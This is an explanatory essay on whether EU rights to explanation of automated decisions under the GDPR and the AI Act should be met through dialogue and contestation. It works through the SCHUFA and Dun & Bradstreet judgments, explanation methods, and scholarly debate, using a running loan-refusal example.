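# Should legal rights to explanation be met through dialogue and contestation?

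## The legal duties and the ways of meeting them

A right to explanation legally entitles a person to learn how a computer system made, or helped to make, an important decision about them, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. In the European Union, it rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 law governing how organisations handle information about people, and more recently also on the AI Act of 2024. These laws are fairly clear that the person should get an explanation, but much less clear about how it should be given. An organisation can hand over a document, or it can let the person ask questions and dispute the result, and people disagree about which of these the right requires.

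### One refusal, four responses

Suppose a woman applies online for a €5,000 loan and the lender's computer system rejects her application within seconds. Her credit file lists an unpaid phone bill that belongs to somebody else with the same name. She does not know this, and she writes to ask why she was refused.

The lender could refer her to its privacy notice, where she would read that it uses automated scoring and takes account of income, debts and payment history. The lender wrote the notice before she applied, and every customer gets the same text. All of it may be true, but it doesn't mention the phone bill.

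Or the lender could send her a list of reasons: "adverse payment history; high outstanding debt". The list is at least about her, and the first item gives her something to check, but she cannot find out from the letter which payment it refers to. The notice and the list are both static documentation, meaning information that the organisation fixes in advance or issues once, and that does not change in response to questions.

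If the lender lets her ask questions, she can learn what neither document contained. She might ask which payment counted against her, and be told it was a €300 phone bill from March. She might then ask whether she would have got the loan without it, and be told yes. An exchange like this, with an employee or a chatbot answering, is an interactive explanation. She learns from it only if the answers are true, and a chatbot can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one.

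She still has no loan. To get one, she needs human review, in which a person with the authority and the information to reverse the decision looks at it again. She sends proof that the bill is not hers, the reviewer removes it, and the lender decides again. Challenging a decision as wrong before someone who can change it is called contestation. In recourse, by contrast, the affected person accepts the decision as correct and changes her own circumstances to get a better one next time, for example by paying off debt. Recourse would be bad advice for this applicant because the debt is someone else's.

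A lender could offer dialogue and contestation separately. It could run an excellent chat service without giving users access to anyone who can change a decision, or a review desk for people who don't know what to object to.

### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the deciding organisation to volunteer certain information. Article 13 applies when it collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Under both, the organisation must disclose that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Under Article 13 it must do so when it obtains the data. Usually no decision exists yet, so the information is bound to be general.

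Article 15 lets the affected person ask for information herself, including after a refusal. It uses the same phrase about the logic involved, so some lawyers have concluded that the same general description is enough. Radtke disagrees in *Right to explanation*, arguing that a request would be pointless if it produced only the abstract account already available, and that the organisation is better able to give specifics once it has made its decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since taken the more demanding view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

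Article 12 of the GDPR requires information to be concise, intelligible and easy to access, in plain language. Organisations may provide it in writing or by other means, including speech if the person requests it, but the GDPR does not require them to hold a conversation.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU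 held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that these must include the same rights.

Article 22(3) is the part of the GDPR that comes closest to dialogue, since a right to state one's view is worth little unless somebody considers it. But it does not specify what authority the human reviewer must have or what the organisation must do with an objection. Radtke lists the nature of the right to contest as one of the open questions.

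Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". The article does not contain those words, and lawyers argued for years about whether the omission mattered. Recitals are the numbered remarks at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties on their own.

### Which decisions count

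The difficulty with Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. If a bank buys a credit score from another company and has an employee sign the refusal, the bank can say that a human decided, and the company can say that it only supplied a number.

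The CJEU dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA judgment) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency. Its scores estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan, by assuming that she will behave as people with similar characteristics did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

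The Court read Article 22(1) as requiring three things. First, there must be a decision, a word the Court found broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. On this point the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. It concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

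The Court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ information about the logic, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not give OQ that information either, because banks generally do not have it.

It is less clear how far the ruling reaches. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. A score that a lender weighs seriously against other evidence might fall outside Article 22, and the Court set no threshold for "strongly". The ruling also splits roles awkwardly, because the agency now has to explain the score and hear objections to it, but only the lender can grant the loan.

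The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would widen the contract exception. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi reported, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had removed that change from its draft. The change seems to have returned in the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), where the recital on Article 22 states that an organisation may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could have taken it. The same draft keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on a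 final text could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

The AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The makers must keep technical files for the authorities, and under Article 86 the organisation using the system must give the affected person an explanation. Since the files and the explanation have different readers, an organisation could keep complete files without telling the person anything.

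### How one explains a model

Some models can be explained without a special method. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, gives the example of a decision tree for loan applications, where one can trace the path from income, employment and credit history to the result. Other models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. For these, organisations use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the output afterwards. For example, a lender might run a second program that probes the loan model and ranks payment history as the most important input.

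Two kinds of explanation recur in the law and the experiments. A counterfactual explanation states what difference in the person's data would have changed the outcome, as in "without the unpaid bill, we would have approved the loan". Feature attribution scores how much each input raised or lowered the output, as in "unpaid bill, minus 45 points; income, minus 15".

A small calculation shows where such scores come from. Suppose the lender approves anyone with 600 points or more. A typical applicant, with an average income and no unpaid bills, has 640 points, and the refused woman has 580. The model gives the following results when run on mixtures of her data and the typical applicant's.

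| Income | Unpaid bill | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | 640 | Approved |
| Hers | No | 620 | Approved |
| Average | Yes | 590 | Refused |
| Hers | Yes | 580 | Refused |

SHAP, a common attribution method, builds on Shapley values, which average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be introduced. Her income lowers the score by 20 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes after the bill, so its share is 15. The bill lowers the score by 50 points if it comes first and by 40 if it comes after her income, so its share is 45. Together they account for the whole 60-point drop. LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model's results for applications close to hers.

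The table shows the counterfactual. Without the bill, she would have scored 620 and received the loan, while an average income with the bill still there would have left her at 590. The attribution gives a slightly different figure, because a Shapley value is an average over several comparisons. Adding 45 back to 580 makes 625, a score the model never produced for her.

Douglas argues that post-hoc methods only approximate what a model does and become less reliable as models grow more complex, so the right to explanation is feasible only with models people can interpret. This objection has some force against feature attribution, which summarizes many different comparisons in a single number per input. It seems too sweeping for counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the application without the bill and see exactly how that one change affects the result, however complex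 the model is. This test does not show whether the lender chose the right change to report.

### Three tests for an explanation

Three tests of an explanation are easy to confuse: whether the person can understand it, whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the decision, and whether she can use it to challenge the decision. All three have a basis in EU law. Article 12 requires intelligible information, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU asked for the procedure "actually applied" and tied the right to information to the right to contest.

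Here are four things the lender might send the woman with the stranger's phone bill, assuming its model doesn't use how long people have lived at their address.

| Explanation | Understandable? | Faithful? | Usable for a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have not lived at your address long enough." | Yes | No | No |
| The model's complete code and parameters | No | Yes | Not without an expert |
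| "With €900 more income a month, you would have been approved." | Yes | Yes, if a rerun confirms it | No |
| "We counted an unpaid phone bill of €300 from March. Without it, you would have been approved." | Yes | Yes, if a rerun confirms it | Yes |

The sentence about her address is the clearest and probably does the most harm. She could collect proof of residence, win the argument about her address and still not get the loan. The sentence about income is harder to fault because nothing in it is false, but it leads her to try to earn more money while the wrong entry stays in her file.

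Faithful explanations can also sound absurd, because models work from correlations. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, mention a reported finding that dog owners tend to be worse credit risks. The explanation "We marked you down because you own a dog" could be accurate. It would not help the applicant correct an error, because she does own a dog, but it might give her grounds to argue that a lender should not consider dog ownership at all.

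The obstacles differ too. Dirutigliano and Baldini use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret, because only specialists can read them, or because they are too complex for anyone to follow. Plain language helps with specialist material but not with secrecy. With a very complex model, it may make the problem worse, because a simpler account has to leave out more of the model's behaviour.

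An affected person can judge whether she understands an explanation, but she can rarely judge whether it is faithful to the model, because that requires access to the model or to someone who has tested it. OQ had her score and a broad outline of SCHUFA's methods, but without the factors and their weights she could not check the score against the outline.

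## What legal scholars have argued

Legal scholars first disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Since then they have mostly argued about what an explanation is useful for, a question that matters more when choosing between documents and dialogue.

### Whether the right exists

Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed early on, without much elaboration, that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation, and recitals create no duties. An earlier draft of the law had included the right, and the legislators seem to have dropped it on purpose. On this reading, Articles 13 to 15 give people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Wachter and her co-authors thought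 this was not enough and suggested ways to make automated decisions more transparent.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single article grants the right, but denied that it was "illusory". They argued that the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 to 15 must at least enable a person to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest. General and specific information are also hard to separate, because somebody with the complete rules of a fixed model and her own data could work out why she got her result.

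This dispute was about wording and drafting history, and the CJEU settled it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) report in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that the ruling recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" whose main purpose is to make contestation possible.

### The case for contestation

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) start from due process, the American constitutional principle that the state may not take something important from a person without giving her a fair chance to object. They argue that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them, including the many that computers now make or shape. Most American proposals would regulate how organisations design and test these systems, which would give the affected person no say in her own case. Kaminski and Urban therefore want individuals to have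 a right to contest decisions, as well as regulation of the systems.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin discusses in *Contestability*, the Supreme Court held that due process required more than a written explanation and a chance to object in writing. New York City gave welfare recipients both before stopping their payments, but did not let them appear before the official who made the final decision. The Court reasoned that many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, and that they could not adjust a written statement to the issues the official found important. This is close to an argument for dialogue over documents, although the Court had in mind a conversation with someone who could restore the payments.

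Due process binds governments, but a lender is usually a private company. Kaminski and Urban would extend the right to private decisions as well. They concede that making AI contestable "might make the use of AI unwieldy", though the burden depends on the kind of right. They sort contestation schemes by two features, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. A contestation rule fixes details such as deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a contestation standard grants the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it. A procedural scheme gives people only a process, while a substantive one also gives them grounds that entitle them to win. Under each combination, a law might treat the woman refused a loan over a stranger's phone bill as follows.

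| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Applicants may contest a refusal." | "Applicants may contest a refusal that relies on inaccurate data." |
| Rule | "Applicants may object within 30 days, and the lender must reply within 14." | "Applicants may object within 30 days. Unless the lender shows within 14 days that the data is accurate, it must delete it and decide again." |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR is a procedural standard. It requires the lender to let the woman contest the refusal, but does not specify what would entitle her to win. The American Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, is much closer to a substantive rule because it lists what counts as a billing error and sets deadlines for both sides. The last version in the table also puts the burden of proof on the lender, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* recommends.

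Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that people need evidence as well as a procedure. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check whether the score is right or how similar applicants fared. Stewart proposes letting people rerun the system with altered inputs to see whether the outcome changes, which would not require disclosing how the model works inside. In support, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), compared with 1 of 11 (9%) for those without any access.

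The gap is striking, but it is weak evidence of what access would do for other people. Stewart writes that it almost certainly reflects selection effects, meaning that the cases with access also differed from the rest in other ways. Some choices in the method probably widened it. The search for regulatory actions covered consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, all cases that somebody had already won. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases. A fairer test would give access to a random half of the people contesting a refusal and compare how many refusals were overturned in each half.

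Six of the cases concerned online platforms. In all six, the plaintiffs had full access to evidence but lost because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but they illustrate why it matters whether a law gives people grounds on which they can win.

### Explaining and justifying

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it in *Beyond explainability* (2021). An explanation describes the system, whereas a justification appeals to some standard outside it. If the lender tells the woman that an unpaid phone bill took 45 points off her score, it has explained the refusal. To justify the refusal, it would have to show that the bill is hers, that unpaid bills are a reasonable sign of whether someone will repay, and that the law allows it to use them. People who contest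 a decision are usually attacking its justification, as the woman does when she accepts that the model took off 45 points but objects that it should not have.

Emre Bayamlıoğlu, whom *From Stem to Stern* (2024) cites for the right to contest, reaches a similar position through the GDPR. Bayamlıoğlu treats the right to contest as a due-process provision and derives from it what the organisation must disclose. On this approach, a disclosure is adequate if the person can use it to build an objection, however much or little it reveals about the model. Marco Almada (2019) adds that people need a channel to someone who can intervene as well as information, and that organisations should build both into a system from the start. Almada would also let people challenge design choices before the system goes into use, such as whether a lender should count phone bills.

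Justifications are easy to write after a decision has been made. A lender whose model had marked an applicant down for her postcode could cite her short credit history instead. That would be a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, but it would not be the reason for this refusal. A justification therefore helps only if it defends the factors the model really used, and the applicant needs a faithful explanation to know what those were. This is an argument against replacing explanations with justifications, but not against requiring both. To test whether adding justifications is worth the effort, researchers could plant errors in a set of decisions, give some people an explanation and others both an explanation and a justification, and count how many errors each group got corrected.

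For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, from European universities and public institutions, about how they understood these ideas. Each expert sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision into their own groups. They then read about the algorithm that the French family benefits agency, the CAF, uses to detect welfare fraud, and discussed it from the position of the agency and of a fictional recipient whom the algorithm had flagged. Finally, they explored a map of the academic literature.

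Schmude and colleagues interviewed experts and had them sort cards about explanation and contestation. The experts largely agreed about explanation, often putting those cards into a single group with a name like "transparency". They divided the contestation cards in many different ways, under headings such as appeals, correction, court remedies and auditing. From the interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which say how a system works, from normative ones, which say why its use is legitimate. One expert remarked that a descriptive explanation does not show that a decision is correct. Most experts knew how to challenge decisions in court, but few knew much about other routes, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. Some had never come across the term "contestability".

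They also argued that explaining individual decisions will not fix the policy if an agency designs a system to punish people or aims it disproportionately at vulnerable groups. One expert expected that institutions that handled contestation properly would be swamped with requests.

The study is good evidence that specialists mean different things by contestation, and that the legal and design literatures have little contact. It is weak evidence about what works because the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, the card sort lasted 30 minutes, and the welfare recipient was imaginary.

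### The case against relying on individuals

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation is probably the wrong remedy because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. A person has to realise that a computer was involved, ask for an explanation, understand it, spot the fault and pursue a complaint. If half of those affected dropped out at each step, about 3 in 100 would reach the end. Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* calls the resulting danger a "transparency fallacy", in which people have an illusion of control when they need practical remedies.

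Some evidence suggests that complaining is hard. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites research by Sarah Myers West on social media users, including 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of them ran into difficulties, and some platforms offered no review.

Edwards and Veale also argue that some harms show up only across groups. A rejected applicant of 58 cannot see that younger people with the same qualifications got interviews. Stewart gives the example of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company that paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its software rejected older applicants. Stewart says that data on many applicants exposed the pattern. According to the EEOC's complaint, one rejected woman applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and was offered an interview.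 She found a group-wide harm on her own by changing one fact, although few rejected applicants would think of doing so.

Individual complaints can also help people other than the complainant. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that such complaints are a valuable way to discover systemic errors. Checks across groups, meanwhile, can miss errors in individual cases. An audit of 10,000 loan decisions might show that the lender's model is accurate and fair overall, but miss that one applicant's file contains a stranger's phone bill. This seems a good reason to have both individual complaints and checks across groups, as Kaminski and Urban propose.

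Another doubt is whether human reviewers would improve decisions. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. This is a serious problem if the reviewer only reconsiders the information the model already used, but less so if the applicant provides new information, such as proof that a bill belongs to someone else.

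How far to rely on individuals to challenge decisions depends on facts that organisations could collect. The most useful would be what share of wrongly treated people complain, and whether an organisation that loses a complaint corrects the same mistake for everyone else. If few people complain and each successful complaint corrects only one case, Edwards and Veale are correct that the individual right achieves little.

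### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models at all when the stakes are high. Rudin argues, as Douglas later did, that post-hoc explanations are only approximations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design". Metikoš and van Domselaar also describe the Rashomon effect, in which different methods yield contradictory but plausible accounts of the same model. Rudin, Babic and Cohen conclude that organisations should use models simple enough for people to read directly.

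If they are right, letting people question a black-box model does not solve the problem. A chatbot based on a post-hoc explanation can only give more approximations, and the person cannot tell which of several conflicting accounts it is using. Rerunning the model without the phone bill would still give an exact answer, but the applicant has to think to ask for that or trust the lender to think of it. With a readable model, she could see every factor that counted.

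The usual reply is that simple models may be less accurate, because they miss patterns that complex ones can find, and that simple models may also cost more to build. Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones for at least some tasks, including predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the trade-off varies between uses, so it needs to be measured for each one.

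Opaque and readable models should also be compared on the errors that remain after people contest decisions, not on their accuracy before any complaint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque model gets 500 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong and a readable one gets 600 wrong. If applicants get 10% of the opaque model's errors corrected, 450 remain. The readable model does better if applicants get more than 25% of its errors corrected (150 of 600). A real comparison would require knowing how often each model errs and how many more errors people catch when they can read the model. Applicants would still need to contest a readable model's decisions. It would have refused the woman too, because the mistake was in her file.

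### Being heard without changing anything

A good conversation might also satisfy people without helping them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews decades of research on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the way an authority reaches its decisions. People care a great deal about telling their side and being treated with respect, even when they lose. MacCoun calls this a double-edged sword because it helps people accept fair decisions but also makes them easier to manipulate.

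The clearest evidence is a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley. Students did a simulated job in which the experimenter set their workload. Some had no chance to comment. Others heard a demanding provisional schedule, gave their views, and then got a schedule closer to what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that the schedule was final but that he would welcome their comments. He listened and then repeated his decision. This group still rated the procedure as fairer than the students with no say did, and felt that they had more control. The students who gave their views before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but they also got a better schedule, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from being consulted before the decision.

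MacCoun also describes a case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement but feared the plaintiff would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement.

MacCoun warned that procedures that feel fair can placate people even when the outcome is unfair. A patient chatbot could placate a refused applicant in the same way at very little cost. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) applies MacCoun's warning to explanations and criticises the CJEU for leaving organisations to choose what they disclose.

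A fair process does not always placate people, though. MacCoun cites research by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair, however fair the trial had been. The woman with the stranger's phone bill knows that she does not owe the money, so a courteous conversation may do little to console her. Applicants who cannot tell whether the lender made a mistake are probably at greater risk of being placated. Being heard also has some value, whatever the result. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats contestation as one of the things that lead people to accept an authority as rightful, but also requires impartial review and effective redress.

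Satisfaction surveys cannot show whether a service merely placates people, since placated people would also report being satisfied. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. For example, a lender could take applications it knows contain errors, explain its decisions to some applicants by letter and to others in conversation, and record how fair they found the process and how many got the error corrected. If the conversations raised the fairness ratings but not the number of corrections, they would be placating applicants, as MacCoun warned.

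## A refused phone contract: the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and the AI Act's right to explanation

The leading European judgment on the right to explanation concerns a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused to sign or extend the contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how D&B had reached that result. The CJEU ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

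### Winning without getting an explanation

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her any more. It had already given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

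That phrase was of little use to CK. Even if she had known that her age, address and sex each counted for a third, she would not have known whether her age had raised or lowered the score. On 23 October 2019 the court found that D&B had infringed Article 15 of the GDPR, because its answers did not let CK understand how it had calculated the score.

After the decision became final, CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make D&B comply. The city refused in January 2020 because it considered that D&B had done enough, although D&B had sent CK nothing new since losing. CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court, whose reference to the CJEU records the refusal (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

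That court had to work out exactly what D&B owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that D&B had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value (for example, if D&B treated everyone aged 30 to 39 alike)

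With all four, CK could have recalculated her own score. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what it told her. This seems sensible, because it is much harder to invent a formula that fits a year of scores than one that fits a single person's. But such a check may involve other people's data.

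The information D&B had given CK, including the score, showed a very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false, so in February 2022 it asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles people to verify an explanation. It reasoned that otherwise any organisation could supply incorrect information, and the right to an explanation would be useless.

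### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU started with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", whose wording varies between the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise that the information should be useful, the Romanian relevant, and the Spanish and Polish important. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic", and the Court adopted both meanings.

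The Court then tied the information to the rights in Article 22(3), which cannot fully protect people who respond without understanding the reasons for a decision. It concluded that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, and that the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

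A privacy notice written before the decision cannot meet this standard, because it cannot describe what happened to CK's data. A single well-written letter could meet it, since the Court required D&B to make the explanation concise and intelligible but not to answer follow-up questions.

The Court also held that neither sending a complex formula nor describing every step of the process in detail is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. This was a problem for CK as well as for D&B. The expert had put the formula on the list so that CK could check the score, but the Court assessed it as a way of helping her understand the score. The Court did not forbid organisations to disclose formulas, but it quoted official guidelines under which the GDPR does not necessarily require disclosure of the full algorithm, so CK cannot count on getting it.

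D&B might instead send a counterfactual explanation. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An example would be "With an address in another district, you would have passed." The Court offered this as one possibility for this kind of profiling, not as a general rule.

It treated the contradiction between the good score and the refusal as two problems. If D&B had never sent CK the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand it as her own personal data. If that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, D&B also had to explain the difference by describing how it had reached the result that led to the refusal.

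The Court treated errors in the underlying data separately. A person who wants to check whether her data is correct should rely on her general right to see it, under the opening sentence of Article 15(1). The woman who was refused a loan over a stranger's phone bill would therefore need access to her data to find the bill, and an explanation to learn that it led to the refusal. If she asked only for her data, she might see the bill among hundreds of entries without knowing that it mattered.

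### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see but should not refuse her all information.

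This helps people in CK's position, since D&B can no longer decide for itself what it may keep secret. But CK may now have to argue about material that only D&B and the authority have seen. The Vienna court asked what rights she should have in that situation, and the CJEU gave no specific answer.

The problem may come up less often than D&B's defence suggests. A competitor could learn a lot from the expert's list, but very little from a statement that one customer would have passed with a different address. Organisations will find it hard to claim that short explanations of this kind contain secrets, although such explanations are also harder to check.

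### Who can tell whether the explanation is true?

Metikoš objects that the GDPR and the CJEU provide "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". This seems wrong about what organisations owe. An organisation that describes a procedure it did not use has not explained the procedure "actually applied", and the Court did not let D&B leave the contradiction in CK's case unexplained.

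The objection is much stronger if it is about checking that the explanation is accurate. The Vienna court asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to determine whether it is accurate. The CJEU answered this together with the questions about content and did not say that the person must be able to determine this. The Vienna court also asked whether an authority or court that receives secret material must verify the explanation given to the person, and in reply the CJEU mentioned only the balancing of interests.

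CK noticed a problem because the score she received was favourable, even though she had been refused the contract. If D&B had sent her a low score and a plausible but invented reason for it, she probably would not have noticed that the reason was false.

Data protection authorities are better placed to check explanations, because the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks and binds their staff to secrecy. They could take a sample of explanations, rerun the models with the changes that the explanations mention, and count how often the result changes as stated. The judgment does not oblige them to do this. A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, but few people will litigate for years over a €10 phone contract.

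Metikoš points out that organisations that choose their own explanations also have an interest in avoiding blame. But the judgment may require more than Metikoš allows when no method can reliably explain a model. If complexity is no excuse, an organisation that cannot find out what its model did cannot give the explanation it owes, and arguably should not use that model for such decisions. The Court did not draw this conclusion, and a national court would be taking a large step if it did so alone.

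Another worry is delay. Metikoš expects organisations to use the trade-secret procedure to gain time, because the authorities that must do the balancing are already overloaded. CK's case is consistent with this, since more than five years passed between her victory in 2019 and the CJEU's ruling. Some of that time went on settling the law, which the next applicant will not have to wait for. But it also held up another case, about the data protection authority's failure to decide a complaint, which the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (the Federal Administrative Court that had ruled for CK) suspended until the CJEU had answered the Vienna court.

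### After the judgment

The case went back to the administrative court in Vienna, which had to apply the ruling. It is unclear whether CK ever received her explanation, because no later decision in her case seems to be publicly available.

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body about the ruling. Later that year the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a complaint that the privacy group noyb had brought on behalf of an individual against another agency, KSV1870. It found that KSV1870 had breached Article 22 and its duties to provide information about an automated score.

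Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a case that went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. SCHUFA had sent a man a table of every score for him that it had passed to its clients in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not say why. According to Pfitzer, a lawyer, the court requires explanations that people can understand.

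The German court also made it easier to prove that a score decided the outcome. It accepts as evidence that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. This helps rejected customers because the GDPR's right to an explanation of a score depends on how heavily the agency's client relied on it, which they cannot observe.

Even an accurate explanation may not give someone like CK grounds to object. heise online's *Bonitätsscoring ohne Anhaltspunkte* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court permits credit scoring without any real information about how a person pays her bills. If CK learned that D&B had marked her down for her age and address, those details might be correct and their use lawful. She would then need another argument, such as that the score discriminated against her.

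### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a second right to explanation. The European Parliament added it in 2023, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only individual right in the strict sense that the Act gives affected people.

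A person has the right if an organisation bases a decision about her on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, marking exams, granting public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. It also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the article excludes these. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

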